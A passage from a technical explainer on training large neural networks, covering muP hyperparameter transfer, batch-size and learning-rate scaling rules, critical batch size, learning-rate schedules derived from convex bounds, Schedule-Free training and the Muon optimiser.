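| muP, standard weight decay | η/16 | λ | 1/4 of the narrow model's |
| muP, independent weight decay | η/16 | 16λ | same as the narrow model's |

Standard weight decay follows muP's theory and makes the wide model's updates too small. Independent weight decay eventually cancels muP's adjustment, and the settings transfer. Kosson and colleagues also found the learning rate transferred moderately well with no weight decay. Without it, the weights grow until their size is proportional to the learning rate, so each update's size relative to the weights no longer depends much on that rate. This may explain why Everett's group got good transfer without weight decay.

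muP's assumption fails because batches are large. Suppose a batch contains B tokens and the layer has n inputs. A token's own gradient contributes an amount 1 to the change in its output. Each of the other tokens contributes about 1/√n, in an unrelated direction, so together they contribute about √(B/n). With a batch of 1,048,576 tokens and a width of 2,048, this comes to about 23, so interference from other tokens dominates and the total depends on width. Early in training the gradients of different tokens are similar and add up, which makes muP's assumption a good one. Later they become less similar.

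If this is right, muP's learning rates work mainly as an extra warm-up. In the 16-times-wider model, relative updates start at a sixteenth of what they would be without muP, and gradually catch up. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping muP's scaling and multiplying the learning rate by

m^(t/T − 1)

for the first T steps, where m is the width ratio and t is the current step. With m = 16, the multiplier is 1/16 at the start, 1/4 at the halfway point and 1 at the end. The best learning rate transferred well with this schedule, although muP was slightly more stable at high rates. Lengthening the usual linear warm-up to half of training did not have the same effect. In image networks with residual connections, the extra warm-up wasn't needed at all.

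Haas and colleagues had reported that alignment barely depends on width, which seems to contradict this, but the two groups measured different things. Haas's group took the total change in the weights over about 2,000 batches and divided by its spectral norm, which reflects only the direction that the change stretches most. Kosson's group took single updates and divided by the overall size of all their entries. Haas's group warns that measures of overall size can mislead when changes spread over many directions. But Adam's learning rate sets the size of the entries, not the spectral norm, so Kosson's measure is closer to what an engineer controls.

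Despite this criticism, the recipe still works with independent weight decay, and Kosson and colleagues consider it a perfectly good way to train. But the explanation for it holds only early in training, which also fits what the YuLan-Mini team suspected when their loss jumped despite muP.

### Depth, batch size and training duration

Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and they train on more data with larger batches. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) combines rules for all of these changes.

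For depth, they multiply each block's contribution to the residual connection, so that a model k times deeper than the proxy computes

x + k^(−α) × f(x)

At the start of training, the outputs of different blocks are mostly unrelated, so their sum grows as √k, and α = 1/2 keeps it steady. During training, the changes in the blocks can all push the output in the same direction, so their total effect grows in proportion to k. The multiplier cancels this growth fully when α = 1 but only by a factor of √k when α = 1/2, so in that case the learning rate has to fall by another factor of √k.

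In CompleteP, a depth rule published earlier in 2025, Dey and colleagues recommended an exponent of α = 1 because they found that transfer got worse with α = 1/2. Mlodozeniec and colleagues could not reproduce this. In their tests, the learning rate transferred with both values, and 1/2 gave a slightly lower loss in the largest model. They note that the public code for CompleteP uses one ε for all weights, contrary to CompleteP's recommendation. Both groups agree that a deeper model needs a multiplier, but the best exponent remains uncertain.

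The batch-size rule treats training as a random walk. In a small batch, the gradient is mostly noise, and Adam scales it so that each weight moves by about the learning rate η per step. Random steps partly cancel, so after s steps the noise has moved a weight by about η√s. If the batch is four times larger, the same data provides a quarter as many steps, so η must double to keep η√s the same. Malladi and colleagues derived this square-root rule for Adam in 2022, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended it to weight decay, which must also double. In their tests, neither the learning rate nor the weight decay transferred across batch sizes without the correction.

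For longer training with the same batch size, they again keep η√s constant, so four times as many steps means half the learning rate. They hypothesized this rule and then tested it. The best learning rate followed it almost exactly, but only with one dataset and one schedule (cosine decay). The rule's exponent is 0.5. Bjorck and colleagues had earlier fitted exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 for different model sizes, and Shigida and colleagues used 1/3 for nGPT.

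Each row below gives the adjustment for one change from the proxy, and an engineer who makes several changes multiplies the factors together:

| Change from the proxy | Block multiplier | Learning rate, hidden weights | Weight decay λ, hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times wider | same | ÷ 4 | × 4 |
| 4 times deeper, α = 1 | ÷ 4 | same | same |
| 4 times deeper, α = 1/2 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 | same |
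| 4 times larger batches, same data | same | × 2 | × 2 |
| 4 times more data, same batch size | same | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 |

The first row includes independent weight decay, since λ rises as the learning rate falls. A model four times wider than the proxy, trained on four times as much data with the same batch size, would need an eighth of the proxy's learning rate and twice its λ.

### Separate settings for each part of the network

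Once settings transfer, an engineer can tune far more of them on a small model than would be practical on a large one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave each of 13 component types, such as attention weights and embeddings, its own learning rate, weight decay, starting weights and Adam settings. They tuned these on a 50-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens.

Tuning was difficult because training diverged abruptly when some learning rates were too high, and the limit for each component depended on the rates of the others. Random search mostly failed, so the researchers tried small changes around the best settings found so far. To keep the search manageable, they tuned one factor for each component type and one for each depth, then multiplied the two, instead of tuning every component in every layer. Tuning all the layers separately afterward brought almost no further improvement.

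At the small scale, a model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separately tuned one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues then transferred both sets of settings to a model with about a billion parameters, without further tuning. The separate settings still sped up training, by a factor of 1.32 according to one summary of the results and by 27 per cent according to another. Both sets were transferred with the same rules, so the gain comes from finer tuning and not from muP itself. The gain was considerably smaller at the larger scale, and the researchers don't know whether the cause is imperfect transfer or a smaller benefit in large models, so a frontier developer can't assume that separate tuning would reduce compute by a quarter.

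### Fitted laws against transfer

Two comparisons from 2026 reached different conclusions about muP. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) tuned small networks at a width of 48 and compared muP transfer with a dense grid search at each larger width. The transferred settings were consistently close to the best in the grid and better than settings copied without adjustment, even when the larger network started from the smaller one's trained weights. The researchers then relied on muP for language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, where a dense search at full size would have taken too much compute.

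Zhou and colleagues worked at a larger scale and preferred a fitted law. They trained mixture-of-experts models with between 550 million and 3 billion parameters at several learning rates, for about 120 billion tokens each. They extrapolated the losses to longer runs and fitted

learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For muP, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter proxy on about 200 billion tokens and added rules for depth, weight decay and training duration. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using each method.

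The fitted law won at both sizes. After a final stage on another 100 billion tokens of high-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter models had these scores:

| Benchmark | muP transfer | Fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 42.23% | 43.51% |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 40.58% | 42.81% |

The smaller of these tests provides little evidence about width scaling. The proxy had half as many parameters as the target, so if parameters grow as the square of width, the target was only about 1.4 times wider. muP's width rule would then lower the hidden learning rate by less than a third, and the loss usually changes little near the best setting. Most of the difference probably comes from other choices, such as the starting weights or the rule for longer training. The 12-billion-parameter test involved a larger jump, but it changed depth as well as width, so it can't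 show which rule failed.

The comparison also doesn't test muP's main advantage, which is that the search takes little compute. If compute is estimated as parameters times tokens, seven trials on the proxy would take nearly half as much as the 12-billion-parameter run. The GPT-3 search in *Tensor Programs V* took only about 7 per cent as much compute as the full run. Fitting the law also took a lot of compute, about nine-tenths as much as the 12-billion-parameter run if Zhou's group trained all four small models at all seven learning rates on their list. However, they could reuse the law for later models.

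Fitted laws can also disagree. With ten times more data, Zhou's law cuts the learning rate by more than half, whereas the formula from Li and colleagues doubles it. Part of the reason is that Li's formula also raises the batch size by a factor of 3.7, while Zhou's group kept it fixed. Under the square-root rule, the larger batch accounts for a factor of 1.9, so at a fixed batch size Li's learning rate would barely change, while Zhou's would still fall by more than half. The groups used different schedules and architectures, so both laws may be right for their own settings, but an engineer can't tell from the formulas which one applies to a new setting.

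Zhou and colleagues also tuned separate learning rates for the embeddings, output layer, hidden weights and router (the part that sends tokens to experts), and found no significant benefit. This seems to conflict with the speed-up that Mlodozeniec's group measured, but Zhou's group tuned only learning rates, one component at a time, and treated differences in loss of up to 0.01 as negligible. Reducing the loss by that amount can still take a noticeable amount of extra training.

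muP may have added little partly because the architecture had changed since 2022. Zhou's models normalised the queries and keys in each attention block, and their attention scores didn't grow with width even under standard scaling. When the team removed this normalisation, the scores blew up as *Tensor Programs V* had described.

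## Batch size and learning-rate schedules from simple models of gradient descent

Engineers also have to choose a batch size and how to change the learning rate during training. The theory behind these choices is about how gradient descent behaves on a bowl-shaped loss when the gradients are noisy. It takes only a little algebra and mostly ignores the network's layers and widths. Engineers were already using several of the rules that theorists derived this way.

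### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, because each chip can compute the gradient for its own share of the examples. But for a fixed amount of data, larger batches also mean fewer steps, so each step has to make more progress.

In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) cut the time to train a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet from 29 hours to one hour, with the same accuracy. They increased the batch size from 256 images on 8 GPUs to 8,192 on 256 GPUs and set the learning rate by the linear scaling rule, which multiplies it by k when the batch is k times larger.

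Goyal and colleagues justified the rule informally. If the gradient barely changes over k small steps with learning rate η, those steps move the weights by kη times the average gradient. One step on a batch k times larger uses the same average, so it needs a learning rate of kη to move the weights as far. The assumption fails early in training, when the network changes quickly, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data. It also fails for very large batches, and accuracy fell quickly when batches exceeded about 8,000 images.

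Alex Krizhevsky was already scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size by 2014, though his error rate rose by 1 per cent when he went from batches of 128 to 1,024. Theory at first supported a different rule. Averaging over B examples divides the variance of the gradient by B, so the learning rate must be proportional to √B to keep the noise in each step the same size. Hoffer and colleagues proposed this square-root rule in 2017.

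The mistake was to compare single steps, since the run with larger batches takes fewer of them. Suppose both runs use E examples, and so take E/B steps. For one weight with true gradient G and a variance of σ² between examples, the total movement has two parts:

movement due to the gradient = (E/B) × ηG = EG × (η/B)

variance due to the noise = (E/B) × η²σ²/B = Eσ² × (η/B)²

Both depend on η and B only through η/B, so multiplying η and B by the same factor k changes neither. Jastrzębski and colleagues made this argument in 2017 with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a path that combines steady drift with continuous random motion. The SDE approximates gradient descent well when the steps are small.

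Adam needs a different rule because it divides each gradient by its recent size. The earlier random-walk argument showed that the learning rate must grow as √B to keep the effect of the noise the same. When noise dominates, the recent size is about σ/√B, so the movement due to the gradient is

(E/B) × ηG / (σ/√B) = (EG/σ) × (η/√B)

This also depends only on η/√B, so the square-root rule preserves both parts. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, proved that an SDE approximates Adam under fairly general conditions and derived the square-root rule from that SDE.

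Their full rule also changes Adam's running averages, which keep a fraction β of their old value at each step. Larger batches mean fewer steps, so the averages have to forget more per step. For a batch k times larger, 1 − β must be k times larger and ε must be divided by √k:

| Setting | Original batch | Batch 4 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| β for the average gradient | 0.9 | 0.6 |
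| β for the average squared gradient | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ε | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

If the first β starts at 0.9, the rule reduces it to zero when the batch is ten times larger and makes it negative for larger batches. The derivation assumes that β is close to 1.

Malladi and colleagues tested the square-root rule on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy differed by at most 3 per cent across batch sizes from 256 to 8,192. In larger tests, the gap was at most 1.5 per cent for image models and 0.5 in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) for language models. Engineers had already found a square-root rule by experiment for LAMB, a relative of Adam published in 2020, so both scaling rules were in use before anyone had derived them correctly.

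The proof for Adam is also disputed. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) argues that Malladi's rule keeps the equation the same but changes the starting value of one of its variables, so the path can still differ. In practice, the square-root rule is a decent approximation. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found experimentally that the best learning rate grew as B^0.56 for batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. For a batch eight times larger, that means multiplying the learning rate by 3.2, compared with 2.8 under the square-root rule and 8 under the linear one.

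There may be no single correct exponent for scaling the learning rate with batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) analyses a bowl-shaped loss with noisy gradients and finds that the right scaling shifts from square-root to linear as a direction's curvature increases relative to its noise, so one learning rate can't suit every direction. In a language-model test, making the batch 16 times larger partway through training raised the loss. Keeping small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001 per cent of directions removed up to 59.5 per cent of the resulting gap in loss over the next 8 per cent of training. Keeping them in the same number of random directions barely helped.

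### How large a batch is worth using

The scaling rules give the learning rate for a larger batch, but not the point at which increasing the batch size stops being worthwhile. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived an estimate of that point from a quadratic model of the loss.

Take one weight with curvature a and true gradient G. A batch of B examples gives an estimate of G with variance σ²/B. After one step, the expected change in the loss is

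−ηG² + ½aη²(G² + σ²/B)

The first term is progress. The second is the penalty for overshooting, and noise makes it larger. The learning rate that lowers the loss most is

η = (1/a) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = σ²/G²

and with that learning rate the loss falls by

(G²/2a) / (1 + B_noise/B)

If the gradient noise scale, B_noise, is 1,000, a batch of 100 gives 9 per cent of the greatest possible progress per step, a batch of 1,000 gives 50 per cent and a batch of 10,000 gives 91 per cent. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is well below the noise scale, but most of the extra computation is wasted when it is well above.

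In a real network, the exact formula weights each direction by its curvature:

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

where H is the matrix of curvatures, Σ holds the variances and covariances of the gradient between examples, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. Measuring H is expensive, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly used a simplified version, tr(Σ)/‖G‖². It is exact only if the curvature is the same in every direction. When training is spread over many GPUs it costs almost nothing to measure.

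The model also shows how the batch size trades time against data. With a batch of B, matching the progress of one noiseless step takes 1 + B_noise/B steps. If the noise scale stays constant, the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss are

S = S_min × (1 + B_noise/B)

E = S × B = E_min × (1 + B/B_noise)

where S_min is the number of steps needed with enormous batches and E_min = S_min × B_noise is the number of examples needed with tiny ones. Multiplying the two ratios removes B:

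(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues defined the critical batch size as E_min/S_min, estimated by fitting this curve to real training runs. If S_min is 10,000 steps and E_min is 10 million examples, the critical batch size is 1,000:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 500 | 30,000 | 15 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 4,000 | 12,500 | 50 million |
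| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much an engineer values faster training over less computation.

The curve fitted most training runs well. McCandlish and colleagues then compared the critical batch size with the simplified noise scale, averaged over training. These are some of their results:

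| Task | Critical batch size | Simplified noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| CIFAR-10 classification | 900 | 2,000 |
| House-number classification | 500 | 4,000 |
| House-number image compression | 40 | 2 |
| Language modelling (tokens) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota, one against one (game frames) | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" concluded that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude. The prediction missed by more than that for image compression, where it was 20 times too small, but even this error is small compared with the 75,000-fold variation in critical batch sizes. Before this work, engineers had little basis for predicting whether a new task called for batches of hundreds or millions.

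The noise scale usually grew at least tenfold during training, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the noise stays about the same. It depended on the loss a model had reached and hardly on the model's size. *OpenGNS* (2026) found the same pattern in image, language and diffusion models scaled with muP, so measurements on a small model may help choose the batch size for a large one.

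### From GPT-3 to direct measurement

OpenAI used the noise scale within a year and a half. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) say they measured it during training to guide their choice of batch size, which leaves open how closely they followed the measurements. The batches ranged from 0.5 million tokens for the smallest models to 3.2 million for the one with 175 billion parameters. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei worked on both the noise scale and GPT-3.

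In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly, defining it as the batch size above which the loss of efficiency exceeds 20 per cent. This is stricter than the earlier definition, which allows twice as many examples. They found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens, D, and fitted a law in which it is proportional to D^0.47. Ten times as much data therefore allows batches about three times as large. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used this law to choose its batch sizes, reducing the predicted limit by 20 per cent and rounding down to a power of two.

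Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found a way to measure the critical batch size with less compute. They took copies of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They continued training from each copy for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, using the square-root rule for the learning rate. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller batches.

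The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens, in both models. The simplified noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and in the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. The difference in definitions makes the discrepancy more serious, because Merrill's test allows almost no increase in the loss. It should therefore give a smaller batch than McCandlish's, but it gave a much larger one.

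Merrill and colleagues point to two assumptions behind the noise scale that fail here. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with Adam. The simplified formula also assumes equal curvature in every direction. McCandlish and colleagues had listed uneven curvature as a weakness, but the only language model they tested was a single-layer recurrent network, for which the two measures agreed well.

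The new test also has a weakness late in a run planned for 600 billion tokens. Training on another 2 billion barely lowers the loss by then, so a batch size that wasted much of the data could still pass. A full training run gives better evidence. Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model again, starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice as the critical batch size grew. The model reached a slightly lower final loss than in the original run, with 43 per cent fewer steps.

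An engineer who trusted the noise scale in these models would have chosen batches that were too small. That wastes time but not data, which may be why the error did not cause obvious trouble. The critical batch size is still a useful concept, but for language models, measuring it directly now looks safer than estimating it from the noise scale.

### Growing the batch during training

If the critical batch size grows during training, the batch size should grow too. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that the best batch size is proportional to the square root of the noise scale, but predicted a saving of only about 4 per cent for their house-number classifier. The measured benefit was sometimes larger, and they could not explain why. In *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024), a 111-million-parameter language model trained with a steadily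 growing batch size outperformed one with a fixed batch size throughout 2.2 billion tokens of training.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes a larger test, on a mixture-of-experts model trained on 500 billion tokens. Raising the batch size in stages from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower training loss and better benchmark results than a fixed batch size of 4 million. Also raising the learning rate by the square-root rule, as Merrill's method does, brought no improvement.

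The two results are compatible if they serve different aims. The square-root rule is meant to keep the noise constant, so that training follows the same path in fewer steps. Keeping the learning rate fixed lets the noise fall as the batch grows, which helps towards the end of a run.

Large developers already increase the batch size during training, but according to *LIBRA* (2026) they still tune the schedule by hand for each model. Llama 3's batch size went from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million. MiniMax-01's started at 16 million and doubled three times, to 128 million. DeepSeek-V3's grew from 3,072 sequences to 15,360 over 469 billion tokens.

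### Why the learning rate falls

Lowering the learning rate also reduces noise. In the earlier one-weight example, with loss ½aw², each step multiplied the weight by (1 − ηa). If each gradient also has noise with variance s², each step adds noise with variance η²s². The average squared weight V stops changing when

V = (1 − ηa)²V + η²s²

For a small learning rate, this gives V ≈ ηs²/(2a), so the loss settles at about

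½aV = ηs²/4

Longer training can't bring the average loss below this floor. Because s² = σ²/B, halving the learning rate lowers the floor as much as doubling the batch size does.

A lower learning rate reduces the loss floor caused by gradient noise, but it also slows training. With a curvature of 1, a rate of 0.1 brings the weight to 37 per cent of its starting distance from the minimum in about 10 steps. A rate of 0.001 takes about 1,000 steps, but its floor is 100 times lower. A schedule that starts with a high rate and finishes with a low one gives both speed and a low floor.

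For years, engineers mostly used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak down to a low value. The shape depends on the length of the run, so the engineer has to choose that length in advance. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedules avoid this by holding the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowering it only at the end. The loss usually falls slowly in the constant phase and then sharply as the learning rate is lowered. To train for longer, an engineer can continue from a copy of the model saved before the learning rate was lowered.

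The one-weight model explains why lowering the learning rate helps, but not when to start or how fast to go.

### Bounds for a loss that isn't convex

Convex optimisation gives more precise answers. A convex function is bowl-shaped, in the sense that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Neural network losses are not convex. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. If the loss were convex, the average of the two sets of weights would be at least as good as either, but averaging makes the two units identical and usually raises the loss. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) states the common view that classical convex theory offers no guidance on schedules for such losses.

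The basic convex bound takes only a few lines. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, G the largest gradient length and T the number of steps. Call the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum the excess loss. By convexity, each step reduces the squared distance to the best weights by at least 2η times the excess loss, apart from an increase of at most η²G². The squared distance starts at D² and can't become negative, so

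2η × (sum of excess losses) ≤ D² + Tη²G²

average excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The best constant learning rate is η = D/(G√T), which gives a bound of DG/√T. With noisy gradients, the same result holds on average.

This bound covers the average loss over the whole run, whereas engineers keep the final weights. In 2023 Defazio and colleagues published a refined analysis of the final weights under any schedule, in *When, Why and How Much?* One form of the bound is

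final excess loss ≤ D²/(2R₀) + (G²/2) × (m₁ + sum of ηₖmₖ/Rₖ over all steps k before the last)

Here ηₖ is the learning rate at step k, R₀ is the sum of all the learning rates, and Rₖ is the sum of those after step k. mₖ is the average learning rate from step k onwards, with higher rates weighted more heavily.

The ratio ηₖ/Rₖ compares a step with all the steps that remain to correct its noise. With a constant learning rate it becomes large near the end, and the sum grows with the logarithm of T. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, mₖ shrinks as the ratio grows, and the logarithm disappears. For a run of 100,000 steps, the formula gives these values when each schedule uses its own best peak:

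| Schedule | Bound, as a multiple of DG/√T | Best peak learning rate, as a multiple of D/(G√T) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| Constant, then linear fall over the last fifth | 2.2 | 0.51 |
| Linear fall from the start | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A short decay at the end therefore gives nearly all the benefit. Defazio and colleagues concluded that linear decay to zero has the best worst-case performance. It also did better overall than the usual schedules, including cosine, in their experiments on a range of tasks. Engineers had long used linear decay, so the theory mainly gave them a reason to prefer it.

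### From matching loss curves to choosing schedules

In 2025, Schaipp and colleagues found in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling for Large Model Training* that the bound and the measured losses of language models had very similar shapes. With a WSD schedule, for example, both drop sharply when the learning rate starts to fall. The theory did not guarantee this agreement, because a bound only limits how bad the result can be.

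They then used the bound to set learning rates for Llama-type models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. In one test, they extended a finished schedule to a longer run and used the theory to choose the learning rate for the additional steps. In the other, they found the best peak learning rate for one schedule and used the theory to convert it for another. Conversion is necessary because the best peak for linear decay is nearly twice that for a decay over the last fifth of the run (second column of the table). Both uses noticeably improved training. This is good evidence that the theory can help choose settings, but weak evidence about large runs because the models were small.

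The bound also implies that the best learning rate for a run of length T falls as 1/√T. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reached the same rule from their random-walk argument.

Convex theory may work partly because the proof needs much less than full convexity. The proof only compares the weights visited during training with each other and with the target, so the loss can have any shape elsewhere. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) reports that training becomes weakly convex after a short initial period. The paper uses the convex bound to build scaling laws for the loss and the best learning rate, and extrapolates them to runs up to 80 times longer and models up to 70 times larger than those used for the fit. Extrapolation is a stronger test than fitting curves to completed runs.

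*WSqD* (2026) turns the theory into a new schedule. It replaces the constant phase of WSD with a learning rate that falls slowly:

η = c₀ / √(t + T₀)

where t is the current step, c₀ sets the overall scale and T₀ stops the rate from being too high at the start. A final decay follows, as in WSD. According to the theory, the best c₀ doesn't depend on the length of the run, and in experiments it stayed nearly the same. The best peak for WSD changed with run length, so an engineer who extends a WSD run may find that its learning rate was wrong from the beginning.

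*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) derives schedules with these shapes from a model of how the loss depends on the whole history of learning rates, rather than from convexity. In some cases the best schedule is a smooth decay. In others, the schedule that would otherwise be best exceeds the highest stable learning rate, so the best option is to stay at that limit for a while and then decay, much as WSD does.

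The convex predictions can also fail. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) reports that Schaipp's approach misses a reversal in the ranking of WSD and cosine schedules. The paper attributes progress to how far each step rotates the weights, which the learning rate alone does not determine. Van Laarhoven's analysis of normalised networks gives a reason to expect this, because only the direction of the weights affects the output of such networks. Schedules based on rotation recovered the reversal and did better than tuned linear, cosine and WSD schedules. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced the method, so an independent test would be useful.

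### Training without a schedule

The DG/√T bound on the average loss holds with a constant learning rate. In a convex problem, the loss at the average of all the weights visited is no higher than the average loss, so an engineer could skip decay and use the averaged weights. In deep learning, simple averaging tends to work less well than a good schedule, partly because the average includes poor weights from early in the run.

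Schedule-Free training, which Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes where the gradient is computed. It keeps two sets of weights, a fast one (z) and their running average (x):

y = (1 − β)z + βx

z ← z − η × (gradient at y)

x ← (1 − c)x + cz

With β around 0.9, the method computes the gradient at a point close to the average. In the simplest version, c is 1/t at step t, so x is the plain average of all the fast weights. The engineer uses x as the finished model and can stop training at any time, because the method doesn't depend on a planned length. Schedule-Free AdamW won one track of AlgoPerf, a public competition between training algorithms, in 2024.

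*ScheduleFree+* (2026) extends the method to larger language models and finds that their losses follow the convex rate closely. After an initial period, the loss fits

loss = f* + C/√(t + t₀)

where f* is the value it approaches, C is a constant and t₀ allows for warm-up. To halve the remaining excess loss, training has to run about four times longer. The formula fitted the last three-quarters of a run with 2 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. In a much longer run, with 500 million parameters and 500 billion tokens, early losses predicted later ones very accurately. The estimated f* was 2.072 for the smaller model and 1.887 for the larger.

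Losses under ordinary schedules don't follow this curve, and theorists had usually dismissed the convex rate as unrealistic for neural networks. Predictable losses are useful because they let an engineer judge early whether more training is worthwhile. But they don't show that Schedule-Free training reaches a given loss with less computation than a well-tuned schedule. A model with 2 billion parameters is also far smaller than the leading commercial models.

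## Muon: an optimiser built on the size of matrix updates

Batch sizes and schedules affect how far each training step moves the weights, while the optimiser, usually Adam, determines the direction. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in October 2024, computes that direction differently. Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers, whereas Muon works on the whole matrix and makes each update act about equally strongly in every direction. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has used this method to train a trillion-parameter model. Researchers still disagree about how much computation Muon saves and why.

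### What counts as a small step

Let G be the gradient for one weight matrix W. A small step ΔW changes the loss by about

⟨G, ΔW⟩

which means multiplying matching entries of the two matrices and adding up the products. On its own, this formula would favour an infinitely large step, so steepest descent looks for the step that lowers the loss most for its size. The answer depends on how one measures size. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, showed that some well-known optimisers differ mainly in this choice, once one switches off their running averages:

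| Measure of size | Steepest step | Related optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squared entries (Frobenius norm) | Follows the gradient | Gradient descent |
| Largest single entry | Moves every entry by the same amount | Adam |
| Spectral norm | Moves every direction by the same amount | Shampoo, Muon |

The spectral norm of ΔW, written ‖ΔW‖ here, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. When a layer receives an input x, the step changes the layer's output by ΔWx, so the spectral norm limits how much one step can alter what the layer passes on. For a single linear layer with squared error and inputs of a standard size, Bernstein and Newhouse proved that

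new loss ≤ old loss + ⟨G, ΔW⟩ + ½ × (d_in/d_out) × ‖ΔW‖²

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The step that minimises the right-hand side is the steepest one under the spectral norm. Extending the argument to deep networks with other losses takes more elaborate mathematics.

### One strong direction and one weak one

Any matrix G has a singular value decomposition, G = USVᵀ. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular input directions of length 1, and the columns u₁, u₂, … of U are the matching output directions. S is diagonal, and its diagonal entries s₁, s₂, …, called singular values, are the factors by which G stretches each input direction.

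Now take a step −ηT, where T has spectral norm 1. The predicted fall in the loss is η times

⟨G, T⟩ = s₁ × (u₁ᵀTv₁) + s₂ × (u₂ᵀTv₂) + …

T can't stretch any vᵢ beyond length 1, so none of the brackets can exceed 1. They all equal 1 when T = UVᵀ, so the steepest step is

ΔW = −ηUVᵀ

This update keeps the gradient's singular vectors and replaces every singular value with 1. In the full theory, the step size η is also proportional to the sum of the gradient's singular values, but Muon omits this factor and uses an ordinary learning-rate schedule.

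Suppose a 2-by-2 gradient has singular values of 10 and 0.1, with input directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) and output directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The three kinds of step, before the minus sign and the learning rate, are:

| Step | First row | Second row | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.85, 3.54 | 6.36, 4.85 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Signs only | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 and 0 |
| UVᵀ | 0.96, −0.28 | 0.28, 0.96 | 1 and 1 |

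Gradient descent moves the strong direction 100 times as far as the weak one. The sign step, which is Adam without its averages, does not affect the output for an input along (1, −1). Only UVᵀ moves both directions equally. For an input of (−0.6, 0.8), UVᵀ changes the output by 1, while a gradient step with the same spectral norm changes it by 0.01.

The immediate benefit is tiny, though. When both updates have a spectral norm of 1, UVᵀ lowers the predicted loss by 10.1 times the learning rate, and the scaled gradient lowers it by 10.001 times the learning rate. If Muon's advantage is much larger than this 1 per cent, the weak directions must matter over many steps, which a single-step derivation doesn't cover.

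### Five rounds of multiplication

Computing U and V exactly at every step would take far too long. Muon approximates UVᵀ with a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications, the operation that GPUs do fastest. It first divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Each round then computes

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Substituting X = USVᵀ shows that U and V stay the same and that each singular value s becomes as + bs³ + cs⁵. In the example, the two values change as follows:

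| Round | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

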